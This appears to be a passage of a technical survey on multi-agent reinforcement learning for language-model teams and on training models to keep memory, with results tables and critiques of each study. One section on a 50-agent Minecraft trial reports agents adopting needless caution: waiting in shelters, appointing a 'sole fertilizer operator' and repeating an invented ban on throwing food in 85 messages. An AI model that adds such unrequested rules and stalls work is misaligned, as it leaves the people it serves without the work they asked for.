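Rewards can be shared or individual. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a joint reward because individual rewards must be carefully designed to encourage collaboration. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, tested both kinds of reward on a task in which each agent held a number that the others needed. Agents with individual rewards failed to learn to coordinate. Writing a message uses tokens, and under an individual reward the reader gets the benefit, so each agent does best by reading messages and sending none.

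### Pairs that write code, do mathematics and solve puzzles

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested their turn-by-turn branching method in *Stronger Together*, another version of the paper introduced earlier as *Stronger-MAS*. Each run continues from the best of four replies. They call the method AT-GRPO because it groups replies by agent and turn. If all roles share a model, their groups are combined in one update; otherwise, each group is used to update the model that produced it.

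The researchers trained pairs of agents on three kinds of task:

- In coding, a tester writes tests and a coder writes the program, and both revise their work until the program passes.
- In mathematics, one agent runs Python or a calculator and the other reasons its way to the answer.
- In puzzles and planning, one agent proposes actions and the other calls tools and reports what happened. The tasks are small Sudokus, the box-pushing game Sokoban and Plan-Path, which requires a route across a 10-by-10 grid.

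The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, with reasoning mode off and a limit of four turns. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in some of the tests.

| Test and model size | Single agent | Single agent, trained | Pair, untrained | Pair, trained, shared model | Pair, trained, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 1.7B | 7.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
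| Sokoban, 1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Sokoban, 8B | 9.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path, 8B | 12.0 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, 8B | 22.8 | 25.7 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| AIME 2024, 8B | 18.3 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench, 1.7B | 22.2 | 23.8 | 35.9 | 39.6 | 35.2 |

On Sokoban, training raised the larger model's pair from 16 to 98 percent, but the smaller model's pair rose only from zero to 11.5 percent. The smaller model's result probably reflects a known weakness of GRPO, which has little to reinforce when almost every attempt fails.

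In coding, the gains are smaller and come largely from the workflow. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the trained pair beat the trained single agent by an average of 7.6 points over three tests. The untrained pair was already 5.1 points ahead, so training added about 2.6. The single agent also had to answer coding and mathematics problems in one turn, without running tests and revising. On the planning tasks, it wrote out a plan, while the pair could use tools and check the result.

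Zhao and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the tool-using agent had learned to write standard search algorithms, while its partner had learned to interpret the output and correct the final list of moves. They also tested whether the two agents needed to be trained together. On Plan-Path with the smaller model, agents trained separately scored 11.0 and 14.5 percent alone and 16.0 percent as a pair, while a jointly trained pair scored 96.0 percent. This is strong evidence that training the agents together works better than training them separately, though a single agent with the same tools and four turns might have learned the same routine.

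Whether separate models are worth the extra memory depends on the agents' roles. At the smaller model size, separate models beat the shared model by 1.0 to 3.1 points on all three coding tests, but lost by 4.4 points on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test. The researchers argue that coding and testing are distinct jobs, while both mathematics agents have to reason, so each can learn from the other's training data.

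### When a learned critic helps

AT-GRPO saves compute by dropping all but one branch at each turn, and it needs a score for every reply. The MAGRPO method of Liu, Liang and colleagues is closer to ordinary GRPO. The agents respond at the same time without seeing one another's replies. The software scores their combined result, compares several joint attempts, and uses the resulting advantage to update each agent. On writing and coding tasks, the agents learned to cooperate in several ways.

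Over several turns, this kind of sampling becomes expensive. A later paper from the same group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, gives the number of model calls for a full tree of attempts. With n agents, K samples at each point and H turns, it is

n·K·(K^H − 1) / (K − 1)

With two agents and four samples each per turn, the full tree takes 8 calls for one turn, 40 for two, 680 for four and about 2.8 million for ten. AT-GRPO needs only 32 calls for four turns. The full tree gives a better estimate of how good each early reply was, because it averages over many continuations. If those continuations are independent, a four-turn tree reduces the variance of the first turn's estimate by a factor of 256. However, a ten-turn tree requires too many calls to be practical.

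The alternative is to bring back the critic that GRPO removed. The critic V estimates the reward still to come from the history h so far, and the training signal for turn t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(h_{t+1}) − V(h_t)

If the critic predicts a reward of 0.4 before the agents' third turn and 0.7 after it, that turn gets a signal of +0.3, assuming no immediate reward and γ = 1. The algorithm can compute this signal without waiting for the episode to end or exploring a tree of continuations.

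CoLLM-CC uses one central critic that reads all the agents' histories, while CoLLM-DC gives each agent a critic that reads only its own history. On short writing tasks with frequent rewards, both performed about as well as methods that learn directly from sampled returns, such as MAGRPO, so the critic brought no clear benefit. On coding tasks with sparse rewards and longer tasks in Minecraft, CoLLM-CC did best. The methods without a critic needed many more samples, and CoLLM-DC struggled to converge.

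A separate critic for each agent makes value harder to estimate, because the value of an agent's position depends on teammates that are changing and that the critic cannot observe. A central critic has access to the teammates' histories. However, all agents receive the same δ_t, so the critic helps identify which turn was useful but not which agent made it useful.

### Learning to direct other models

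A developer can train just the orchestrator, the model that directs the others in a team. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that directs a pool of larger models from different companies. The Conductor selects the workers, writes instructions for each, and controls which of them see one another's output. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the team's result. It can also select itself as a worker, which lets it review a first result and organize another round.

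The trained Conductor outperformed every individual worker on difficult reasoning tests, including LiveCodeBench and the science test GPQA. This is more interesting because the Conductor is small and presumably could not have solved many of the problems itself. But it can call several strong models on one question, so comparing it with a single call to the best of them favors the Conductor. Giving that model the same number of calls would show more clearly how much the Conductor's instructions contribute.

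LEAD-RL trains both a main agent and its subagents. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it for web research, with one model in both roles. The main agent can search by itself or send out up to 16 subagents, which work in separate contexts and return short reports.

Training the subagents brings back the credit problem that Moonshot avoided by freezing Kimi K2.5's subagents. LEAD-RL has another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, label each report as helpful, neutral or harmful. The judge sees the correct answer and the subagent's evidence, but not what the main agent finally answered. The label then limits which team advantages the subagent can inherit:

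| Label | Team advantage +1 | Team advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The algorithm then scales these values down so that a run with many subagents doesn't dominate the update. A "helpful" label earns no reward of its own, which removes one way to exploit the judge. The team earns a reward only for a correct final answer, not for delegating or finishing quickly.

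Wu and colleagues compared several versions of Ling-3-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, on the web research benchmark BrowseComp. Critical steps are again the main agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each group. Speedup is total steps divided by critical steps. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Version | Accuracy without subagents | Accuracy with subagents | Tokens per question | Critical steps | Speedup |
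|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0 | 58.0 | 330,700 | 251 | 1.69 |
| After supervised training | – | 72.5 | – | 403 | 1.35 |
| Then RL on main agent only | – | 70.4 | – | 422 | 1.42 |
| Then RL on all, same credit | – | 71.0 | – | 323 | 1.39 |
| Then LEAD-RL | 66.5 | 73.5 | 336,900 | 244 | 1.71 |

Quality rose by 15.5 points from the original model to the final one. Supervised training on example runs added the first 14.5 points, and LEAD-RL then added one. That one point could be chance, because BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, which gives a score in this range a sampling error of about 1.2 points. LEAD-RL's lead over the other two kinds of reinforcement learning is larger, at 2.5 and 3.1 points, and it was the only one of the three that did not lower accuracy.

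The final model scored much better than the original while using only about 2 percent more tokens per question.

Parallel speed also ended close to its starting level. Supervised training had made the critical path 61 percent longer, and LEAD-RL then shortened it to slightly below its original length. A speedup of 1.71 is modest for a system that can run 16 subagents at once. The figure is also idealized because it treats every step as equally long and ignores the time agents spend waiting for web pages or a free processor.

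The runs without subagents help separate gains in teamwork from gains in general skill. Before training, delegation made the model slightly worse. After training, delegation added 7 points, but the model also improved by 7.5 points when working alone, so about half the total gain has nothing to do with delegation. Some larger models benefited from subagents without any LEAD-RL training. For example, Qwen3.8-Max went from 63.2 to 72.3 percent.

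### More subagents, no less time

Wu and colleagues warn that redundant subagents can inflate the speedup ratio. If ten subagents each spend four minutes on the same question, the system looks very parallel, but the answer arrives no sooner than it would from one.

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on a benchmark of 400 problems in eight kinds of task, including downloading files, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. The orchestrator may not use tools or answer by itself, so it has to choose subagents from a pool of models and combine their results. The benchmark separately measures the "parallelism rate", which is the average number of subagents running at once, and the "parallelism gain", which compares the time the work would have taken in sequence with the time it actually took.

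Kimi K2.5 had the highest parallelism rate, but Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain, using a moderate number of simultaneous subagents. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, in particular whether it avoids needless waiting and repeated jobs.

Higher spending was generally associated with better results in mathematics and file downloading, but not in five of the other tasks. A language model graded each stage of the orchestrators' work and scored them lowest on combining the subagents' results, so a swarm can gather material quickly and still produce a poor answer.

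### Coordination or more attempts

If one agent solves a problem 20 percent of the time, at least one of four independent copies will solve it 59 percent of the time, and at least one of eight will solve it 83 percent of the time. This baseline is called best-of-N. A team that beats one agent but not N independent agents may have gained nothing from talking.

Jha and colleagues designed *s3* around this comparison. Their teams are copies of one small model without assigned roles or a turn order. Each agent has a tool for sending messages and another for reading them, and decides when to use either. The team's reward is

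R = S·(1 − 0.25·f)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and f is the share of the team's total token allowance that it used. A successful team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875. A successful team earns at least 0.75 however many of its tokens it uses, so a team never does better by failing with fewer tokens. Each update compares eight independent teams on the same problem, and every token a team produces gets that team's advantage.

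The solo model trained on the same problems, with the same number of individual attempts per update and the same token allowance for each agent. If a team of four made eight attempts, the solo model made 32. At test time, the researchers gave the team and the solo model the same number of agents and the same token allowance. They also trained teams without messaging, which received the team reward but could not coordinate.

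In one task, each agent explored its own copy of a maze with a single exit, and the team succeeded when any agent found it. A maze of the size the paper describes has 391 rooms and can take 780 moves to search completely, which is more than a single agent can usually make. The agents can save effort by telling one another which branches they have taken or ruled out. Communication reduced repeated work by nearly half, and the trained teams beat best-of-N by up to 9.4 percentage points.

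This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of a gain from coordination itself, but it is limited. The models were tiny, the maze was artificial, and the largest margin found was 9.4 points. The test had 32 problems, each attempted once in each of six repetitions, so a score near 50 percent has a sampling error of roughly 3.6 points.

In the other task, agents had to combine information. Each agent received a number from 1 to 99, and one agent had to submit all the numbers in order. Agents trained in teams of four and tested in teams of eight solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest baseline. This ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline must have solved less than 4 percent of the problems, and agents that cannot exchange numbers have almost no chance on this task. The result shows that training taught the agents to communicate, but not that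 a team is the best way to solve problems that one agent could handle.

### A team for fifty dollars

Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), the first part of a series on multi-agent training, provides a version of the number-sorting task that runs in about five hours on two H200 processors and costs roughly $50. Four agents share Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The team earns a reward when one agent submits the complete ordered list, minus a penalty for the tokens the agents generate.

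oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news report on the experiment, gives the main results. Over 75 updates, the success rate in training rose from 6.6 to 82.3 percent (averages of the first and last five updates). The number of tokens per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. On 32 problems held back from training, the final version solved 26, or 81 percent.

The experiment also tested whether extra attempts could replace training. With eight tries, the untrained team solved 37.5 percent of the problems and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. In one try, the trained team achieved more than twice that success rate with a thirteenth of the tokens, so the gain did not come from using more tokens at test time. But a single agent given all four numbers would not need messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about when to use a team.

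A second, shorter run in Hugging Face's training library TRL reached 60.9 percent on the held-back problems after 50 updates. This supports the basic result but does not fully replicate the 81 percent.

### Unfamiliar partners and larger teams

A larger team is a harder test of communication. If each transfer of a number succeeds with probability q, an agent in a team of N receives every other agent's number with probability q^(N−1). When q is 90 percent, this probability is 73 percent in a team of four and 21 percent in a team of 16. When q is 99 percent, it is 97 percent in the team of four and 86 percent in the team of 16. Agents in a larger team also have more messages to read, which leaves less room for their own work.

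Jha and colleagues trained with four agents and tested with up to 16, and the teams kept an advantage over the controls. They gave the agents random names in each episode and listed teammates in random order to prevent rigid habits, such as expecting a particular name to always collect the numbers. But the added agents were copies of the same trained model, so the experiment tested larger teams, not unfamiliar partners.

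When Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of their two trained agents on Plan-Path, success fell from 96 to 6 percent, which shows how much the agents had specialized. Testing whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners would instead mean keeping their roles the same and pairing agents from different training runs, as cross-play does.

The Conductor comes closer to working with unfamiliar models because its pool of workers varied randomly during training. It learned to adapt to arbitrary sets of open and closed models. However, the workers did not learn, took their instructions from the Conductor, and had no goals that conflicted with its own.

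Kimi K2.5's orchestrator was trained with Moonshot's own frozen subagents and could also use tools itself. SwarmBench incidentally tested it in a different setting, where it had to rely entirely on models from an unfamiliar pool. It ranked ninth of ten orchestrators on average accuracy, with 32.8 percent compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. It did better at delegation, ranking second both in diagnosing computer failures and in a treasure hunt. The ranking can't show how much the change of partners and harness hurt its performance, because the models also differ in general ability, but it does suggest that training an orchestrator in one setting doesn't guarantee good results in another.

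Another approach trains particular communication skills by using different models as speaker and listener. Stengel-Eskin's *Multi-Model Training for Multi-Agent Communication Skills* lists three such skills: expressing confidence accurately, accepting good persuasion while resisting bad, and honestly explaining one's reasoning. The training games often use smaller models to teach larger ones, so the extra partners need little compute. When a model works with strangers, these skills should matter more than any convention for sorting numbers, because a stranger may be wrong or may want to mislead.

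### Fifty agents in Minecraft

In autumn 2026, Y Combinator Labs and the start-up Olam Labs put 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol into the building game Minecraft and asked them to create a thriving civilization. The researchers did not train the agents for the task, though Understanding AI's account of OpenAI's training suggests that the agents may have had some practice in teamwork.

The colony lasted its three hours but did not flourish. According to Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen*, the agents sent about 5,900 messages. An agent called Ada became the leader by accident, because it was at the top of the directory and 46 of the other 49 agents wrote to it first. The randomized order in *s3* prevents this kind of convention from forming.

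Monsters killed agents 22 times in the first 20 minutes. Death was a minor setback, because agents lost their equipment but reappeared immediately, yet the colony became extremely cautious. Ada told everyone to wait in lit shelters until they received a short task. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. After one agent picked up and ate a chicken that Ada had thrown to another, the colony made a rule against throwing food, and agents warned about it in 85 later messages.

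The agents in the Minecraft trial faced no penalty for sending messages that helped nobody. The Hugging Face experiment did penalize such messages, and its trained teams became more successful as they wrote less. The comparison is only suggestive, because the Hugging Face task of sorting four numbers is far simpler than running a settlement in Minecraft, and the Minecraft trial was a single run with one model.

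The researchers also staged contests between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a ten-against-ten match in which a software fault stopped the agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. In the strategy game Mindustry, the GPT team won six of seven games. The researchers thought its hive-like organization worked better there than the Claude team's single leader and democratic decisions. However, two equally good teams playing seven games would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in eight.

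## Experiments that train models to write and use memory

The agents in these teams passed information to one another in messages. A model working alone can do something similar by writing text that it reads later, after the original has left its context window. Researchers call all such text memory. It may serve a single task or persist across tasks, and persistent memory can hold two different things, which makes three kinds in all:

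- A running summary keeps track of a single task, like the summaries that Composer writes.
- Notes about a user or project carry over from one session to the next, like the note about a customer's slow tests.
- Lessons carry over to new tasks, such as a reminder to check century years whenever a date calculation fails.

A model that is good at using one kind of memory may not be good at using another. It usually reads its own summary within minutes, while doing the same task, but it may read a lesson months later, in a situation where the lesson is wrong.

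### Writing, editing and deleting as actions

A single final score can train a model to use memory as long as the model writes and reads the memory in the same episode. Suppose a model reads a long contract in parts, and the software deletes each part once the model has taken notes on it. At the end, the model answers a question from its notes alone. As with Composer's summaries, a right answer also reinforces the note-taking. It reinforces editing and deleting notes in the same way, because these also change what the model can use later.

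*MemAgent*, by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), works much like this. It trains a model to read a long text in parts and rewrite a fixed-length memory after each one. *MEM1*, by Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025), trains a search agent to keep a similar running summary and merge it with its reasoning. The agent sees only its most recent step.

*Memory-R1*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), trains a model to keep notes that last across sessions. This manager model adds, updates or deletes entries, or changes nothing, and it receives a reward if a second model then uses the entries to answer a question correctly. For example, if a user mentions a dog in spring and another in summer, a manager that overwrites the first entry will lose reward when the second model is asked how many dogs the user has.

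### Comparing rollouts that remember different things

Memory-R2, the successor to Memory-R1, also trains a model to keep notes across sessions. Yan and colleagues use one 7-billion-parameter model as both an extractor and a manager, with a different prompt for each role. The extractor reads part of a conversation and lists facts of at most 20 words, each labelled with the line it came from. The manager compares these facts with similar entries in the memory store and decides what to insert, update or delete.

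The training data come from LoCoMo, a set of ten long conversations between invented people. Language models generated the conversations, and human annotators corrected them. The researchers trained on two conversations, with 328 questions, and tested on seven. After the model has built a memory store, a separate answer model retrieves entries from it and answers the questions. The reward is the answers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, minus a penalty if the store exceeds a set fraction of the conversation's length. Each question has a label for the session that contains its evidence, so each session gets its own reward.

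These rewards are still not comparable between rollouts whose stores differ, so Memory-R2 combines two comparisons:

1. In the global comparison, the model goes through all the sessions 16 times. The answer model uses each final store to answer the questions, and the algorithm compares the 16 rewards for each session.
2. In the local comparison, the algorithm picks about half of the sessions. For each one, it takes the store as it stood just before that session in one rollout, and has the model repeat the session four times from there. It scores each resulting store at once and compares only those four.

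The local comparison is fair, but it can't show whether a good entry survives later sessions. The global comparison can, but it may penalize the wrong session. Suppose the model records an allergy in session 1 and wrongly deletes it in session 3. Questions about the allergy belong to session 1, so the low score counts against the correct steps in session 1. The local comparison corrects this if it happens to repeat session 1. But by the published formulas, neither comparison penalizes session 3 for the deletion unless a question about session 3 also depends on the allergy.

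Training starts with conversations cut to 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and finally 32. The results below are for the seven test conversations. The judge is a language model that marks answers correct or wrong and is told to be generous. Mem0 is a widely used memory system that involves no training.

| Method | F1 | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEM1 | 26.6 | 50.8 |
| Mem0 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| MemAgent | 40.7 | 71.5 |
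| Memory-R1 | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Memory-R2 with a 7B answer model | 50.6 | 81.0 |
| Memory-R2 with a 120B answer model | 49.7 | 87.1 |

Yan and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that a small trained answer model can rival a much larger one. But they trained the small model to maximize F1, and the judge scored the large one 6 points higher. MEM1's low score is also unsurprising, since it was designed for running summaries.

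The researchers then tested the method with parts removed, using the 120B answer model throughout. The last column shows the share of required evidence that was never stored.

| Version | F1 | Evidence missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO, no local comparison | 46.6 | 10.2 |
| 32 sessions from the start | 24.1 | 46.5 |
| One role extracts and manages | 39.1 | 18.0 |
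| Separate weights for the two roles | 44.3 | 33.0 |
| Only the manager trained | 45.3 | 16.1 |
| Only the extractor trained | 28.3 | 56.5 |

The local comparison, which is the paper's main idea, adds 3 points. This is probably a real gain, since three runs of the full method had a standard deviation of 0.6. Starting with short conversations adds 25 points, mostly because it keeps training stable. Training on 32 sessions from the start reached an F1 of 47 on the validation conversation before collapsing to 27, so stopping early would have avoided most of the loss. Leaving the manager untrained lowered the score by 21 points, while leaving the extractor untrained lowered it by 4. The manager therefore appears to be the more fragile role when untrained, although Yan and colleagues say it is the extractor.

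### Ordinary files as memory

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese retailer JD.com trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on four kinds of task at once: fixing bugs, answering questions by web research, building machine-learning models, and shopping for a customer. The model had a folder and a command line instead of special memory tools, and it could create, search and edit files as a programmer would.

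When the context is nearly full, the harness prompts the model to write a file of at most 8,192 bytes. It then clears the context except for the instructions and the file's location, so the model has to open the file itself. The model may also keep other files. In the first three kinds of task, the file is in effect a running summary. In the shopping task, it is closer to notes about a user, because the task consists of six purchases for one customer and the harness clears the context after each. However, all six purchases belong to one episode, and the harness deletes the files when the episode ends.

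The reward depends almost entirely on task success, with small penalties for invalid actions. The table gives success rates in percent on 128 new tasks of each kind.

| Version | Shopping | Bug fixes | Web research | Machine learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| Untrained model with Mem0 | 15.6 | 14.8 | 37.5 | 10.9 | 19.7 |
| Trained with six memory tools (AgeMem) | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
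| Trained to summarize (CompactionRL) | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| Trained with files | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

The lead over trained summaries, which resemble Composer's, remained when the researchers trained each version five times, with averages of 55.3 and 47.1. In shopping there was no difference, so a good summary was apparently enough to preserve a customer's preferences through six purchases.

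To check that the model uses what it saves, Luo and colleagues emptied its files the first time the harness cleared the context. Average success fell by 14.1 points, and success in shopping fell by 29.4. Replacing the model's notes with notes from a different task lowered success by 11.5 points. Training had raised average success by 37 points, more than was lost without the notes, so part of that gain very likely came from ordinary skill at the tasks.

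Good notes also don't make up for weak programming ability. The harness cleared the context at least once in 94 of the 128 bug-fixing tasks. The model wrote its notes file and read it back every time, but it solved only 12 of those 94, compared with 22 of the other 34. Longer tasks are harder to begin with, and most of the failures were wrong fixes.

### A note from session 1 that is needed in session 4

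One of the shopping tasks shows how a reward reinforces writing a note. In the first purchase, the customer confirms a black phone case over a grey one. By the fourth purchase, the harness has cleared the context three times. The customer now wants a curtain in a colour that suits the earlier choices, and the shop offers black and light grey.

Each of the first five correct purchases earns a reward of 1/7, and the sixth earns 2/7, for a total of 1. A wrong purchase subtracts 0.01 from the reward and ends the episode. Suppose the model always gets the other five purchases right and, without a note, guesses the curtain's colour correctly half the time.

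| What the model does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Notes "black" in session 1, reads the note in session 4 and buys the black curtain | 1.00 |
| Makes no note and guesses right | 1.00 |
| Makes no note and guesses wrong | 3/7 − 0.01 = 0.42 |

The training algorithm is a form of PPO with a critic that predicts the remaining reward. An action's advantage is the reward that follows it minus the critic's prediction. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward three sessions later counts in full. If the model rarely takes notes early in training, the critic learns to predict about 0.71 at the start of session 1, the average of 1.00 and 0.42.

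Writing the note therefore gets an advantage of 1.00 − 0.71 = +0.29. Continuing without a note gets +0.29 after a lucky guess and −0.29 after an unlucky one, which averages to zero. Over many episodes, the updates make note-taking more likely.

Reading the note earns separate credit. At the start of session 4, the remaining reward is 4/7, or 0.57, if the model buys the right curtain and −0.01 if it doesn't. The critic has no access to files the model hasn't opened, so it predicts about 0.28. Opening the file and buying the black curtain earns a credit of 0.57 − 0.28 = +0.29.

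If each purchase were a separate episode, writing the note would get no credit. Even in one long episode, the credit is noisy, because a pointless search just before the note gets the same +0.29.

### Scoring the memory steps themselves

Rewarding a model only for success cannot teach it to use a tool it almost never tries. When Luo and colleagues trained their model with the six memory tools of an earlier method, AgeMem, it tried to use them in only 53 of 261,941 responses, and 49 of those attempts were malformed. File commands, by contrast, had appeared in the code in its earlier training. AgeMem's original training recipe, which also rewards memory operations, raised the average success rate with the same tools from 25.3 to 38.7 percent.

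*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a running summary directly. At each step, the search agent sees only the previous step, then writes a summary, reasons and calls a tool. The summary's reward is the probability that the model would give the correct answer from the summary alone, minus the same probability for the history it replaces. If the probability is 0.5 with the summary and 0.4 with the history, the reward is +0.1.

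The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages and adds them to the usual ones, but only for the words of the summaries. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −1 but one of its summaries has an advantage of +0.8, the words of that summary get −0.2 and the rest of the attempt gets −1. This reduces the problem noted with Composer, where one failure counts equally against every summary in the chain.

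The method only works for tasks with a known, short answer, so it wouldn't suit a two-day programming job. It may also favour summaries that state a likely answer over ones that preserve doubts and the evidence behind them. Another weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the algorithm compares summaries from different steps and searches, even though some had more information to draw on.

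In *All-in-One Memory*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a separate 8-billion-parameter model to score each memory step their agent takes. The agent can search old records, add a note to a working memory, skip what it found, or stop. The scoring model first learns from fixed rules, such as those that check whether a search found evidence that was still missing. It then learns to prefer the judgements of a stronger reasoning model.

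All-in-One Memory averages the scores for each kind of action and then averages across the kinds, so five easy searches can't outweigh one bad note. If the searches average 0.8, the only note gets 0.4 and the stop gets 0.6, the reward is 0.6. But every word in the rollout then gets the same advantage, including the words of the bad note. MemPO's scores are cruder, but each one affects only the words it was given for. The reward in All-in-One Memory also leaves out the final answer, so training depends heavily on the scoring model being right.

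All-in-One Memory trains an agent to find what it needs for one question, but not to write the permanent store it searches. A separate process, which training doesn't change, divides old conversations into events and indexes them. This preparation accounts for much of the result. On LoCoMo, the agent had an F1 of 55.8 before training and 61.0 after. The 61.0 can't be compared with Memory-R2's 50.6, because the two papers use different models and divide the data differently. Mem0, which appears in both, scores 43.7 in one and 30.6 in the other.

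### Deciding when to distrust a memory

*MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to apply lessons from earlier tasks to new ones. The model's memory starts empty, and during training it condenses its own successes and failures into short, general lessons, each saved with a description of the situation it came from. On a later task, the model can retrieve the three most relevant lessons. Before acting, it has to compare the old situation with the present one, then adapt or reject the lesson. The reward is 10 for completing the task, plus at most 0.1 for following the format.

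The tests used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without memory | 76.4 | 66.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with lessons used unchanged | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| MemHarness | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| MemHarness, lessons used unchanged in the test | 79.6 | 74.6 |
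| MemHarness, no memory in the test | 83.0 | 73.6 |

Lessons used unchanged did more harm than good in the household tasks. A lesson about where to find a mug in one kitchen can waste time in another. The unchanged lessons helped in the shop, perhaps because advice about searching and comparing products applies more widely.

Most of the improvement remained when the researchers switched the memory off for the test. On ALFWorld, MemHarness scored 8.8 points above reinforcement learning without memory, and 6.6 of those points remained with the memory off. Wu and colleagues conclude that practice in adapting lessons made the model better at the tasks in general. The MemHarness model also imitated 200 example runs on each benchmark before reinforcement learning, which may explain some of the difference.

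The evidence that the model learned when to distrust a lesson is weaker. In 1,000 test cases, another language model made small changes to the current situation so that the retrieved lesson no longer applied. On ALFWorld, the model then rejected only 6.4 percent of the lessons, up from 0.6 percent without the changes, and still passed on 37.3 percent unchanged. In the shop, it rejected 78.8 percent of the lessons that didn't apply, but also 72.1 percent of those that did. The model responds to mismatches, but not reliably enough to protect it from misleading memories.

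### Longer tasks and unfamiliar memory systems

MemPO has the clearest results on tasks longer than those in training. It trained on tasks with at most two questions to research and tested on tasks with up to ten. The table gives F1 scores from tests with the same search engine as in training.

| Questions per task | GRPO with the full history | MEM1 | MemPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.6 | 47.7 | 56.5 |
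| 6 | 29.8 | 18.8 | 34.3 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 19.6 | 24.2 |

The summary helps little with two questions, but with ten, MemPO scores more than twice as high as the model that keeps its full history. Over all lengths, it uses 73 percent fewer tokens. Trained memory slows the decline but does not prevent it, since MemPO's score still falls by more than half between two questions and ten.

Yan and colleagues report gains for Memory-R2 on four sets of conversations that it was not trained on. On one version of LongMemEval, a test of chat assistants' memory, F1 rose from 27.9 to 50.6. That version contains only the sessions with relevant evidence, so it tests performance on new conversations more than on longer ones. During training, the average reward per session fell from 0.61 at the end of the 8-session stage to 0.45 at the end of the 32-session stage.

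A memory store may also remain useful after the model that wrote it has been replaced. Memory-R2 used a 120B answer model in training, but its notes also helped a much smaller one that had no special training, raising F1 from 26.4 to 45.2. This suggests that models not involved in the training can understand the notes, and that a later model could probably use them.

A model trained to write to one kind of memory store can find it much harder to write to another. Luo and colleagues trained a model to keep several files, then allowed it only one. Its success rate on shopping tasks fell from 97.1 percent to zero because it kept trying to write the files it had used in training. A model trained with one file from the start learned to put everything there. Customers' memory systems differ at least this much, so training with a single system may leave a gap in condition (e) even as it closes one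 in condition (a) or (b).

The trained skills carried over to other tasks in the same harness. On SWE-bench Verified, file training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.6 to 15.8 percent and a 9-billion-parameter model's from 14.8 to 27.6 percent. A 122-billion-parameter model without this training scored 22.0 percent. These scores are very low for 2026, probably because of the small context and the limit on actions. The training also included thousands of other bug fixes, so the gain isn't due to memory alone.

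All-in-One Memory, trained on LoCoMo, averaged 74.7 on the nine tasks of MemoryAgentBench, 8.3 points more than the next best method. Wu and colleagues report that MemHarness scored 85.9 percent on ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar rooms. However, the scores for the version without memory are identical in familiar and unfamiliar rooms on all six types of task. One set may have been copied from the other by mistake, so the comparison needs checking.

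### Scripted conversations and real users

In LoCoMo, the conversation is fixed in advance, so what the model stores can't affect what anyone says next. A real user may respond to a forgotten allergy by correcting the assistant, complaining or taking their business elsewhere. Real users also expect an assistant to apply what they've told it without being asked, as in the shopping tasks, and seldom quiz it on what it remembers. Memory-R2 needs labels showing which session each piece of evidence appeared in to calculate its rewards, and real users don't provide them.

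The stores are also small. Memory-R2's store held about 480 entries at the end of its longest training stage, or roughly 15 per session. At that rate, an assistant used for one session a day would collect about 5,500 entries in a year, many of them out of date. None of these experiments trained a model on a store that old.

Training does include outdated notes, but the cases are clear-cut. Some shopping tasks include a preference that the customer later changes, or old records that no longer matter, and exactly one sequence of purchases is correct. In Memory-R2, much of the policy on old facts comes from the prompt, which tells the manager to delete an entry only if a new fact contradicts it. That rule would not cover a user who stops being a vegetarian without saying so.

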